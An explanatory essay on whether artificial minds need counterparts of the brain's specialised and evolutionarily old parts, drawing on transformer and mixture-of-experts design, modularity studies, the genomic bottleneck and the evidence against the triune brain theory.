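# Uniform or Brain-Like: Whether Artificial Minds Need the Brain's Specialised and Evolutionarily Old Parts

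## What the question is, and the terms it needs

The human brain consists of parts that differ in their cells, wiring and evolutionary age. The brainstem, where the brain joins the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs working and produces reflexes such as swallowing. The hypothalamus, a small region just above it, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, makes movements smooth and well timed. The basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, help select actions and learn from reward. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, handles most of perception, planning and language. Some of these parts are very old. Fish also have a brainstem, a hypothalamus and a cerebellum.

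Most current AI models lack the brain's distinct, specialised parts. They are transformers, networks that repeat nearly the same layer dozens of times, and their designers let training determine what each layer does. Some researchers think the brain's divisions reflect something any intelligent system needs, so engineers will eventually have to copy them or find substitutes. Others think the divisions are mostly legacy structure, features that persist because ancestors had them and later evolution built on them, so an engineer starting from nothing can ignore them. The "triune brain", a mammalian brain sitting on top of a reptilian one, is a popular but disputed version of this legacy account.

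### Transformers, experts and ablation

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design, used lists of 512 numbers and a stack of six identical layers to read the input. Each layer first applies self-attention, in which every position in the text collects information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens. A small feed-forward network, the same one for every position, then transforms the result at each position separately. The layers are identical in design, but each has its own weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so different layers can end up doing different work.

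Nearly ten years later the pattern still holds, though more loosely. Kimi K3, a very large model that the company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers. According to its model card, 69 use one type of attention and 24 use another. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) explains that every fourth layer, as well as the last, keeps an index of the whole text, while the others carry forward a running state of fixed size. The two types differ in how they reach earlier text, but the design doesn't assign any layer a task such as grammar or arithmetic. The model does have one part with a job fixed in advance, an image encoder, which holds 401 million of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in seven thousand. Real models are therefore highly uniform, but not completely so.

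Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts. In such a model many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, replace the single one in a layer, and a small learned component, the router, sends each token to a few of them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives the standard form. If $x_t$ is the list of numbers for token $t$, the router computes a score for every expert,

$$s_t = W_r x_t + b_r$$

where $W_r$ and $b_r$ are learned. The $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the rest do nothing for that token. Designers can in this way enlarge a model without much extra computation per token. Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, runs 2 of its 8 experts in each layer and so uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 16 experts out of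 896, and 104 billion parameters out of 2.8 trillion, which is under 4 per cent.

The word "expert" is misleading, because the experts in a standard design all have the same internal structure and nobody assigns them subjects. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small number of large experts tend to relearn the same common abilities. Mixtral's developers found that the choice of expert often followed the syntax of a text more than its subject, as reported in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026). A mixture of experts is divided into parts, but how the parts differ in function, if they do, still has to be measured.

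Researchers usually measure specialisation by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and recording which abilities suffer. It is the counterpart of studying a brain lesion. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, call lesion analysis possibly the most authoritative way to examine how a brain divides its functions, but warn that suitable injuries are hard to find and that experiments with single lesions can mislead about causes. Artificial networks remove the first difficulty, since a researcher can disable any part, restore it, and record activity in the same network. Disabling a single part can still mislead, because if another part does the same work, the network's abilities may change very little.

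### Three things that can be uniform or divided

A system can be uniform or specialised in its repeated units, in the rule by which those units learn, and in the work its parts do after learning. People often use evidence about one of these to argue about another.

A transformer is close to uniform in its units and uniform in its learning rule. A language model's main training procedure computes a penalty for each token, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Whether a transformer's parts also do uniform work is an open question that can't be settled from its design. The brain, on the usual account, differs from part to part in all three respects. The cerebellum and cortex contain different cells in different arrangements. Neuroscientists commonly describe the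 cerebellum as learning from errors and the striatum as learning from reward, while much of the hypothalamus and brainstem seems to work with little learning. The cortex taken alone may be more uniform. According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, all its areas run roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs.

*The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) distinguishes two forms of repetition. A designer can repeat a structure and let each copy learn its own weights, or repeat the structure and the weights together. Copies with shared weights differ only in their input, and in some of the networks the paper reviews, they switch roles when an experimenter rearranges their inputs. Copies with their own weights can develop lasting specialities. A transformer contains both forms, because all positions in the text share a layer's weights, while each layer has its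 own. Any lasting division of labour in a transformer must therefore be between layers or between components inside a layer, not between positions in the text.

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, developed a division of labour that no designer had planned. Its developers split the first two layers into two branches, which exchanged no information until after the second layer, only so that they could train the network on two graphics processors. After training, the first layer of one branch detected black-and-white edges and stripes, while the first layer of the other detected broad patches of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same split recurs when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the early layers of other networks, or use a different collection of photographs.

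To check whether the separation between branches caused the split, Voss and colleagues analysed a network whose first two layers have no branches. They examined which neurons in one layer connect strongly to which in the next, and the largest pattern in those connections again separated colour from black and white. So training probably produces this grouping anyway, and the branches make its boundary visible. Two neuroscientists, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, remark in a published comment on the article that many of their colleagues would have expected specialised areas of cortex to need developmental instructions specific to each area. The evidence from these networks concerns the early stages of image recognition, where the useful features are simple and well known, and extending it to planning or language would be rash without further work.

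The example also separates two terms that writers on the brain tend to merge. Structural modularity is a fact about wiring: many connections inside each part and few between parts. Functional specialisation is a fact about work: removing one part harms some abilities and spares others. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how closely the two go together. They built a network from two modules, each with dense internal connections, and showed each module one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise, so each module needed just one bit of information from its neighbour. If $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, a standard measure of structural modularity comes out as

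$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to ½, when the modules have no contact. At $Q = 0.35$, where about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist, the modules showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures that Béna and Goodman used, specialisation began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, with fewer than one in a hundred cross-connections left. Their 2025 study found the same steep curve in smaller modules.

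This is a toy example, and a real brain has many more than two modules. It still shows that even a complete map of the brain's wiring does not establish that the clusters on the map do separate jobs, although people often infer this.

### Three claims that people run together

Three claims tend to travel together in arguments about brains and AI:

(a) Intelligence requires specialised parts.

(b) The brain's particular parts are accidents of descent.

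(c) A uniform design is easier to build and to scale.

(a) can be true even if (b) and (c) are both true. Every country with cars needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but which side a country uses is largely a historical accident. A mind might likewise need some division of labour, even though the division into hypothalamus, cerebellum and the rest reflects the particular history of vertebrates. And (c) is compatible with (a) as long as training produces the specialised parts. An engineer might stack a hundred identical layers, train them, and find by ablation that separate groups of units handle grammar, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. If no network without such groups performed as well, specialised parts would be necessary, the brain's own set would be optional, and the uniform stack would have been the easy way to produce such parts.

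Much therefore depends on how one reads (a). On the weak reading, any capable system ends up with specialised parts, wherever they came from, while on the strong reading, somebody, or evolution, has to put them there in advance. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, offer support for the weak reading. They found that networks can come to process faces and objects separately with no design feature specific to either task. In MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Nancy Kanwisher, a co-author of the study, concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like". She may well be right about faces, but a solution that optimisation favours could still be one of several that work.

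Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for something nearer the strong reading. Salatiello takes the No Free Lunch theorem to show that no single inductive bias (whatever makes a learner favour some solutions before it has seen data) can suit every problem, and concludes that designers should build modules for particular problems instead of one general network. But the theorem concerns all possible problems, and real-world problems have a great deal of structure in common. It also doesn't settle whether the designer or the training has to supply the specialised parts. Salatiello's definition of modularity is very wide, and includes designed parts, structures that emerge in training, and the ordinary layers of any deep network. By that standard a plain transformer is already modular, and (a) is no objection to it.

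The dispute is whether training can produce every part that a mind needs. Even in the simplest transformer, designers choose the penalty that training reduces, so at least that ingredient does not come from training. Innate sources of hunger, pain and reward seem to do a comparable job in animals, so they are the parts that a designer would most likely have to supply.

Claim (c) also needs some care, because a design can be easier to scale without being easier to build. The general case for the claim draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake hand-designed ones. Yet a mixture of experts, a fairly mild departure from uniformity, is harder to run than a plain transformer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* mentions irregular patterns of memory access and the problem of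 keeping any one expert from becoming a bottleneck. Developers accept these difficulties because the design lets them enlarge a model with less added computation.

Some kinds of evidence bear on these claims more than others. Brains are a small sample of the possible designs, so no number of specialised brains could establish (a), but one capable system without specialised parts would refute it. Evolutionary theory can identify pressures that divide a brain, such as the resources that long connections require, and an engineer can then ask whether a computer faces the same ones. Anatomists can find out how old a part is and which animals share it. This matters for (b), but an old part is not necessarily dispensable. It may have persisted because nothing else could do its job. Experiments that damage or rewire animal brains show what those brains depend on, but they are weak evidence about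 a mind that never had a hypothalamus, because the animals' brains developed with one.

Small simulated networks let experimenters change one condition at a time and so find causes, but they are far smaller than any intelligent system. To test (c) directly, researchers have to train uniform and divided models on the same data with the same computing budget. Ablations inside large trained models help show whether training produces specialised parts at all, and therefore whether (a) and (c) can both hold. Deployed cars, robots and software agents show what engineers found workable, but their designs also reflect deadlines, safety rules and old code. Design proposals contain no measurements of their own, but a proposal for replacing the brain's innate drives has to specify which jobs a uniform network would leave undone.

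## Theory: why evolution divides brains, and why a designer might not

Several pressures could have divided the brain into specialised parts as it evolved. Some would act on any thinking machine, while others act only on animals, which grow from a single cell and must stay alive while they grow. Much of the theoretical disagreement about brains and AI is over which pressures belong in which group.

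### The case for many specialised parts

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind consists largely of modules, each shaped by natural selection for a particular problem, such as spotting cheats or finding the way home. This thesis is called massive modularity. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a fairly loose version in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*. He defines a module as a separable part of the mind that has its own function and works without using most of the information elsewhere in the mind. Modules can be untidy, share components, and learn. The desert ant, for instance, has a system for learning the distance and direction of a food source. Carruthers even allows that the system children use to learn words and the one that recovers the shapes of objects may use the same kind of statistical inference. So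 massive modularity is compatible with a single learning rule throughout the cortex, although people often present the two as rivals.

Carruthers argues, partly by analogy with the body, that we shouldn't expect one mechanism to estimate numbers, predict collisions and read other people's intentions, just as we don't expect one organ to do the work of both heart and liver. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Hearts need muscle and livers need enzymes, but the same computer chip can run a chess program or a payroll, and the dispute is about whether mental tasks are more like organs or programs.

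A more ambitious argument is computational. Carruthers argues that a process able to draw on everything a person believes would face a combinatorial explosion, so each process must work from its own small store of information. Writing in the early 2000s, Carruthers added that nearly everyone in AI assumed modularity. Transformers have since weakened this argument. A plain transformer uses all its weights, and so everything it has learned, on every token, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, which is steep but not exponential. The explosion is a risk for systems that search through combinations of beliefs one at a time, and a transformer can predict text without doing so.

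Carruthers also argues that children could not learn a language without innate assumptions about language. Language models have since learned grammar with no such assumptions in their design, though from far more text than a child encounters. Current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which Salatiello equates to 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous reading. That text teaches them much more than grammar, however. This leaves the narrower argument that children need innate assumptions to learn a language in only a few years.

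The argument from desires has held up best. Many things help an animal's descendants in ways too subtle for the animal to notice within its lifetime, so it could never learn to want them from their results. Evolution has to supply the desires, or at least the mechanisms that generate them. This is a good reason to expect built-in goals, but little reason to expect a separate learning mechanism for every subject.

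### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a reason for division that is not specific to thinking. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora joins ten parts into a stable unit, ten of these units into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

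Let $p$ be the chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece, and suppose it is 0.01. Tempus completes $0.99^{1000}$ of all attempts, about 44 in a million, while Hora completes $0.99^{10}$, or nine in ten. Simon concluded that Tempus would need about four thousand times as long per watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, corrects the sum. The expected number of steps needed to assemble $k$ pieces works out as

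$$S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k} - 1}{p}$$

which gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Simon had compared the 100 parts that Tempus loses at a typical interruption with the 5 that Hora loses. But most of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so the average attempt costs Tempus about ten times as much as Hora, not twenty.

The result depends heavily on $p$. At $p = 0.001$, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116. With no interruptions, Tempus needs 1,000 and Hora 1,110, because Hora must also join the units together. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously, but concluded more generally that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. An engineer can get stable intermediate forms without dividing the network, by saving a copy of the whole network periodically during training and returning to it after a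 failure.

The parable also doesn't require specialised units. Hora's units help because they hold together, and they would help just as much if they were all alike. Simon counts a diamond, a crystal of identical carbon atoms, as a hierarchy, though a very flat one. The parable therefore supports structural modularity but doesn't settle whether the parts need different functions. Saltzer suggests that designed systems may escape the pressure towards hierarchy only for a while. MS-DOS and the early web had little or no hierarchy, and people added some later.

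### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

Salatiello's case for problem-specific modules relies on the No Free Lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the theorem with a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range, and someone observes that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0. Yet $19^{16}$ rules, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations. These rules are split equally among the nineteen possible outputs for 0, so averaged over all of them, 0 is no better a guess than 7.

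Ebtekar and colleagues then turn the example into a model of evolution. Each creature is born with one of the possible rules, and each day only those that respond correctly to that day's number survive. If every rule is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces creatures that can cope with new inputs only if some rules are more common than others at the start.

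The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour modules over a uniform network. A hundred specialised modules, together with whatever decides which of them to use, make up one learner, and averaged over all possible problems, that learner performs exactly as well as a uniform network. Choosing the modules means making an assumption about which problems will come up. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone can't justify such an assumption, because past problems carry no information about the next one unless something further is assumed. Every learner therefore needs an inductive bias, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer many narrow biases to one broad one.

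Whether a uniform or a specialised design works better depends on the world it has to learn about. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the structure in data by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. For nearly all possible data, that program is about as long as the data. The chance that any program shortens a random string by 100 bits is at most 1 in $2^{99}$. Real data, however, compress easily. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, reshaped them into images, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks compressed the correct answers well enough to yield a mathematical guarantee of accuracy on new examples. Language models, even before training, assign higher probability to simpler sequences of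 numbers. A single preference for simplicity therefore seems to suit many subjects.

Specialists can still outperform general learners. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal general learner, which no computer could run, that weighs every possible program and favours the short ones. Even this ideal matches a specialist only up to a constant, which can be large if the specialist starts with relevant knowledge. A large constant would be fatal for a foal, which has to walk within hours of birth, but may just be expensive for a company with a big computing budget.

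According to Salatiello's own review, modular networks generalise better when the experimenter knows how a task divides and assigns the modules accordingly, but when nobody knows the task's structure, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent gain. A designer who wants to follow Salatiello's advice would therefore need to know in advance how intelligence divides into problems.

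The economist Robin Hanson has proposed something between a general learner and a set of dedicated modules. He suggests that a brain is general because it has an extra large toolbox of modules and some simple ways of searching for useful combinations of them. Hanson models this on the chemistry of single-celled organisms, many of which make far more enzymes than they need in any one environment. The surplus is a burden, but it lets small changes lead to new abilities. Hanson cites a similar result for logic circuits with four inputs and four outputs. Random changes easily find new patterns of outputs in a circuit with sixteen gates but not in one with four, even though four gates are enough to produce every pattern.

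The toolbox would help explain why people can often recover abilities after brain damage, since other combinations of the remaining tools may do the same job. Hanson also expected AI to improve gradually as people collected more and better tools. So far the large advances have come mostly from training single networks on more data with more computing power. Training may produce a toolbox inside such a network, in which case a general mind would still contain many tools, as Hanson thought, but people would not have to collect them.

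### Tinkering, survival and scarce resources

Evolution could divide the brain only by modifying what was already there, whatever advantages division has. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to a tinkerer. An engineer starts with a plan and chooses or makes parts to suit it, so the electric light bulb did not have to be a modified candle. Evolution has no plan and no fresh materials, so a new organ begins as a modified version of something an ancestor had. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Francois Jacob (1920-2013)*, Jacob thought the comparison applied best to molecules, so extending it to brain regions requires some anatomical evidence. Tinkering is compatible with massive modularity. Carruthers expects many modules to be improvised from earlier structures, much as a penguin's flippers are altered wings.

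Evolution also has to keep its animals alive while it alters them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares two species that end up equally capable. One reaches 98 per cent of its mature performance at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, supply a simple model of what that month costs. If $c(t)$ is an animal's performance at time $t$, and $\alpha$ measures how much its life depends on the task, its chance of still being alive changes as

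$$p(t+1) = p(t)\,[1 - \alpha(1 - c(t))]$$

If the unit of time is a day and $\alpha$ is set at 0.1 for illustration, 94 per cent of the first species are alive after 30 days, compared with only about 45 per cent of the second if it improves steadily over the month. This is a strong reason for animals to be born with whatever they need in their first weeks. Learning can still be better if it leads to better performance in the end, as it may when the environment changes quickly. A language model faces no such pressure, because nothing depends on its answers while it trains and its developers can wait.

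Brains also have to economise on energy and wiring. Salatiello puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, or 3.15 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and in some simulations penalising each connection is enough to produce modules. Wiring constrains computers too, as AlexNet's two branches show. An animal's brain has to be small enough to pass through a birth canal and needs energy every day, but a designer can buy more processors and electricity.

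### What fits in a genome

The genome imposes a tighter limit than energy does. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the human genome at about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which is 2 bits of information, so the whole genome holds

$$3.2\times10^{9} \times 2 = 6.4\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.8\ \text{GB}$$

A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and, on Zador's estimate, $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between them. To pick out one neuron from $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 36.5 bits, so a plain list of where every synapse goes would need

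$$10^{14} \times 36.5 \approx 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits} \approx 460\ \text{TB}$$

That is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, slightly less than the six orders of magnitude that Zador gives. The exact assumptions hardly matter. If every neuron could connect only to its nearest million neighbours, each address would take 20 bits and the list would still need 250 TB. Evolution could have produced a longer genome, but even the marbled lungfish's, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be about 14,000 times too small for the original list.

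So the genome can't contain a wiring diagram of the brain, only rules for growing the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. A genome can specify a large brain with the least information by repeating a unit many times and letting experience set the details, and Zador cites the long-standing conjecture that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. The genome's limited size therefore favours a fairly uniform cortex with learned contents.

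It still leaves room for a surprising number of innate circuits. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a full table of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits. One per cent of the human genome could hold roughly 700 such tables. Carruthers makes a related point in reply to the objection that people have too few genes for massive modularity. He argues that the thesis requires innate learning mechanisms, not innate contents, and that mechanisms can be compact. Shuvaev and colleagues also point out that some innate behaviour, such as a spider's ability to build a web, can't be encoded by identical modules, however many there are.

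Their experiments tested how far a specialised skill can be compressed. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, alongside a smaller "genome" network that took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The genome network had about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression. The large network it generated read 94 per cent of new digits correctly with no further training, against about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. At 1,038-fold compression, the generated network read 79 per cent correctly. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network generated at 92-fold compression scored 76 per cent before any further training and 89 per cent after full training.

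In 2019 Zador suggested that the bottleneck might lead to networks that learn rapidly. The experiments here, from a paper Zador co-authored, mostly didn't support this. The compressed networks started ahead but then learned at the same rate as other networks. A network with innate skill at digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than a blank one. In the photograph experiment, inheriting the wiring of the first two layers helped with a new task, reading house numbers, but inheriting the wiring of the last two layers hurt. These results suggest that evolved brains would work best with general-purpose early processing built in and later stages left open to learning, except where an animal needs one particular skill at once.

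Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined repeated units with a compact genome. Their network is a chain of modules that reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether the sum of the last two digits, the last three, and so on, is odd or even. Each new module has the same internal connections as the first. Reusing the connections between modules in the same way had failed in earlier work, so a small genome network generates them. Training these connections directly takes a number of parameters proportional to $NM^2$, where $N$ is the length of the longest sum and $M$ the number of neurons in a module. The genome network's own parameter count stays nearly constant as the chain grows. These are tiny memory tasks, and in both studies the genome networks learn by gradient descent (small corrections that reduce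 error), not by mutation and selection. The results still show that a short description can produce many copies of one part and connect each copy differently.

### A universal learner

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, turned the genome argument and others like it into a theory of the whole brain. Cannell defined a universal learning machine as one that combines a starting preference for some models of the world over others, an initial measure of what is good, and machinery for learning. Under this hypothesis, the brain learns every significant mental procedure, while evolution supplies only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell reasoned that every extra bit of genetic code takes energy to copy, and that evolution finds short programs far more easily than long ones. The main visual area of the cortex has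 some 200 million neurons, but if it consists of a repeated pattern, the genome needs no more instructions for it than for a small area. Cannell also relied on experiments in which the auditory cortex of ferrets learned to process signals from the eyes.

Readers raised serious objections to the idea that any part of the cortex could learn anything. Particular areas do much the same jobs in nearly everyone, and often in other species too. Damage to one area can cause a specific and lasting disability, such as an inability to recognise faces. And when an area is missing or malformed from birth, another doesn't simply take over its work.

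Cannell replied that an area's position may decide its job, since the visual area is the one that gets signals from the eyes. Cannell also thinks damage proves little, because destroying the place where a brain performs a skill destroys the skill, whether it was learned or innate. Patients often do recover after a stroke, though relearning takes time. Cannell is right that damage proves little, since both theories predict that it would have the same effects. But if the layout of long-range connections determines which area does what, and the genome specifies that layout, then the genome has still divided the cortex, without specifying a different program for each part.

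Cannell also estimated that 99.999 per cent of the information in the adult mind comes from culture. The genome arithmetic gives a similar figure for the share of the brain's wiring that the genome can't specify. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance, because a few kilobytes of innate reward circuitry can determine what the rest of the brain learns. Cannell's own list of exceptions includes that circuitry. The real disagreement with massive modularity is about the cortex, and it is narrower than either side tends to suggest.

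### The bitter lesson and evolution's success

Cannell took the early results of deep learning as support. In his "bitter lesson" of 2019, Sutton gave engineers the same idea as advice, warning that building in "how we think we think does not work in the long ..." (quoted by Ebtekar and colleagues). Computer vision is a standard example. Convolutional networks, whose design assumes little more than that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, overtook programs with hand-designed visual features. Ebtekar and colleagues note that networks with still weaker assumptions have since largely replaced the convolutional ones.

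The lesson is a generalisation from one field's history over decades when computing kept getting cheaper. Salatiello objects that scaling is becoming more expensive and more harmful to the environment, and that developers have nearly used up the public text on the internet. The lesson is also a warning only against building in human knowledge, and a design with many parts, such as a mixture of experts, can work without any human knowledge built in.

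By 2025 Sutton was arguing that language models themselves rely on human knowledge, because they learn by imitating human text, and that systems which learn from their own experience in pursuit of a goal will overtake them. Such systems need a reward signal, which general learning methods don't supply.

Evolution is a general and blind method, so some philosophers have argued that if it could produce human intelligence, capable engineers should be able to as well. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Our own existence therefore tells us little about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Abilities that evolved several times in separate lineages are better evidence, because observers would still exist if those abilities had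 evolved only in their own lineage. How strong the argument remains depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports their estimate that matching the computation evolution used would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. At one doubling every two years, a century multiplies computing power by about $10^{15}$. Engineers therefore have to find a shorter route, which may not lead to the parts that evolution produced.

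### What the inferences leave out

Arguments from brains to machines usually depend on the unstated premise that few designs can have human abilities. Zador, for example, concludes that people want AI to match those abilities so closely that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it", which follows only if the premise is true. In 2019 Zador could say that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Transformers have since gone far beyond a four-year-old in both, without anything that corresponds to a brainstem or cerebellum, so the premise looks false for those abilities, though it may still hold for some physical skills.

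Carruthers argues that a general learner would lose out to specialists, but this applies to AI only if whatever is too slow for an animal is also too slow for a machine. Cannell started from the opposite view, that the brain is a universal learner, and reached a rather similar conclusion, that successful AI will probably resemble the brain because its design is the natural ideal. One reader replied that very different structures can have the same computing power, so even a perfectly general brain might be one of many possible general designs.

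The case for expecting AI to be unlike the brain also has gaps. Evolution left most of the brain's wiring to experience at least partly because the genome is too small to specify it, so a designer with unlimited storage can't infer from this that learning is the better method. The bitter lesson is a separate reason to think learning is better, and the evidence for it has to come from the history of AI. Likewise, anyone who concludes from Jacob's account of evolution as tinkering that a machine can do without a hypothalamus assumes that animals still have one only because their ancestors did.

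## Anatomy: which parts of the brain are old, and which are repeated

The popular case for treating part of the brain as left over from earlier evolution comes from the triune brain theory, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed in the 1960s. MacLean described three brains, stacked in the order they evolved. In his account, the reptilian brain, mainly the basal ganglia, handles instinct and routine. The old mammalian brain surrounds it and adds emotion. The new mammalian brain adds reasoning and language. It is the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex. According to McGill University, the astronomer Carl Sagan is partly to blame for the widespread belief that people have a lizard brain.

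Specialists in brain evolution reject most of this. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, report that these specialists unanimously agree that evolution did not add new brain structures on top of old ones, and that complex abilities did not arrive with the supposedly new structures. Of 14 introductory psychology textbooks that mention brain evolution, 12 got this wrong, according to a passage from the article reproduced in Limitless Beliefs News' *Look out the reptilian brain is still here*.

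MacLean's dates are wrong. Fish and amphibians also have basal ganglia, so these structures most likely go back to the common ancestor of all vertebrates, more than 500 million years ago and long before the first reptiles, as Wikipedia's *Triune brain* explains. The cortex develops from the pallium, the upper part of the embryonic forebrain, which the same early ancestor already had, so it isn't a late addition either. Lampreys, jawless fish whose line separated from ours roughly half a billion years ago, have a pallium with separate areas for vision and touch. In mammals, the pallium became larger and most of it developed six layers.

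The rest of the brain also kept changing. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research found that most areas of mammalian and reptilian brains contain both old neuron types, inherited from shared ancestors, and newer types that only one of the two groups has (BioTechniques, *No, we don't have a 'lizard brain'*).

The cortex and the structures beneath it are both ancient, which rules out the version of the legacy argument in which an engineer copies the supposedly modern cortex and leaves out the older parts. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *My computational framework for the brain*, keeps only one element of MacLean's theory, the contrast between what the cortex does and what the rest of the brain does. He moves the hippocampus (a structure important for memory), the thalamus (which relays signals to the cortex) and the reptilian pallium to the cortical side. He divides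 the brain by whether a part learns its contents during life or gets them from the genome, and whether that division is right doesn't depend on how old the parts are.

### Where the neurons are

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them, or four fifths, are in the cerebellum, which makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are granule cells, which are tiny and much alike. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which leaves fewer than one billion for everything else, including the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and striatum.

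Comparisons of 41 living species suggest that the first mammals had about 2 neurons in the cortex and 8 in the cerebellum for every neuron in the rest of the brain. In humans the figures are about 24 and 100. Relative to the rest of the brain, the number of neurons in both the cortex and the cerebellum has grown about twelvefold, and the ratio between them has stayed near one to four. The theory that a new cortex took over from an old brain does not predict this, because the cerebellum is as old as any of the structures the cortex is supposed to have replaced.

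Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, argue that enlarging an ape's cortex, perhaps by different factors in different areas, could account for much, if not all, of the mental difference between apes and people. They cite the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who says the human brain has three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and attributes the increase to genes that control the number of rounds of cell division before birth. Humans don't seem to have needed new cortical areas. Other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions that neurologists first linked to language. Most apes also have the large spindle cells once proposed as unique to humans, though ours are bigger and more numerous.

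However, Dean and colleagues also describe a study that found more than a hundred genes that were more active in human cortex than in chimpanzee cortex, while in the heart and liver, genes that differed were about equally likely to be more active in either species. Some of the cortical genes may simply help to run a larger cortex, but the finding makes it hard to argue that only size changed.

### Counting kinds of cell

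Counting neurons doesn't show how varied they are, so biologists now read the RNA in individual cells to see which genes each one is using. Every neuron in an animal carries nearly the same genes, but different neurons use different ones. In December 2023, several teams published maps of the whole mouse brain made this way.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, separated brain tissue from 317 mice into single cells, sequenced the RNA of about 7 million, and discarded damaged cells, leaving about 4 million. Software then sorted these by gene activity into 5,322 clusters, all but 117 of them neuronal. To locate each cluster, the team measured the activity of 500 genes in thin slices of another mouse's brain. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse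 brain*, made a companion map by imaging, and the two groups' results largely agree on where the broader categories of cell lie.

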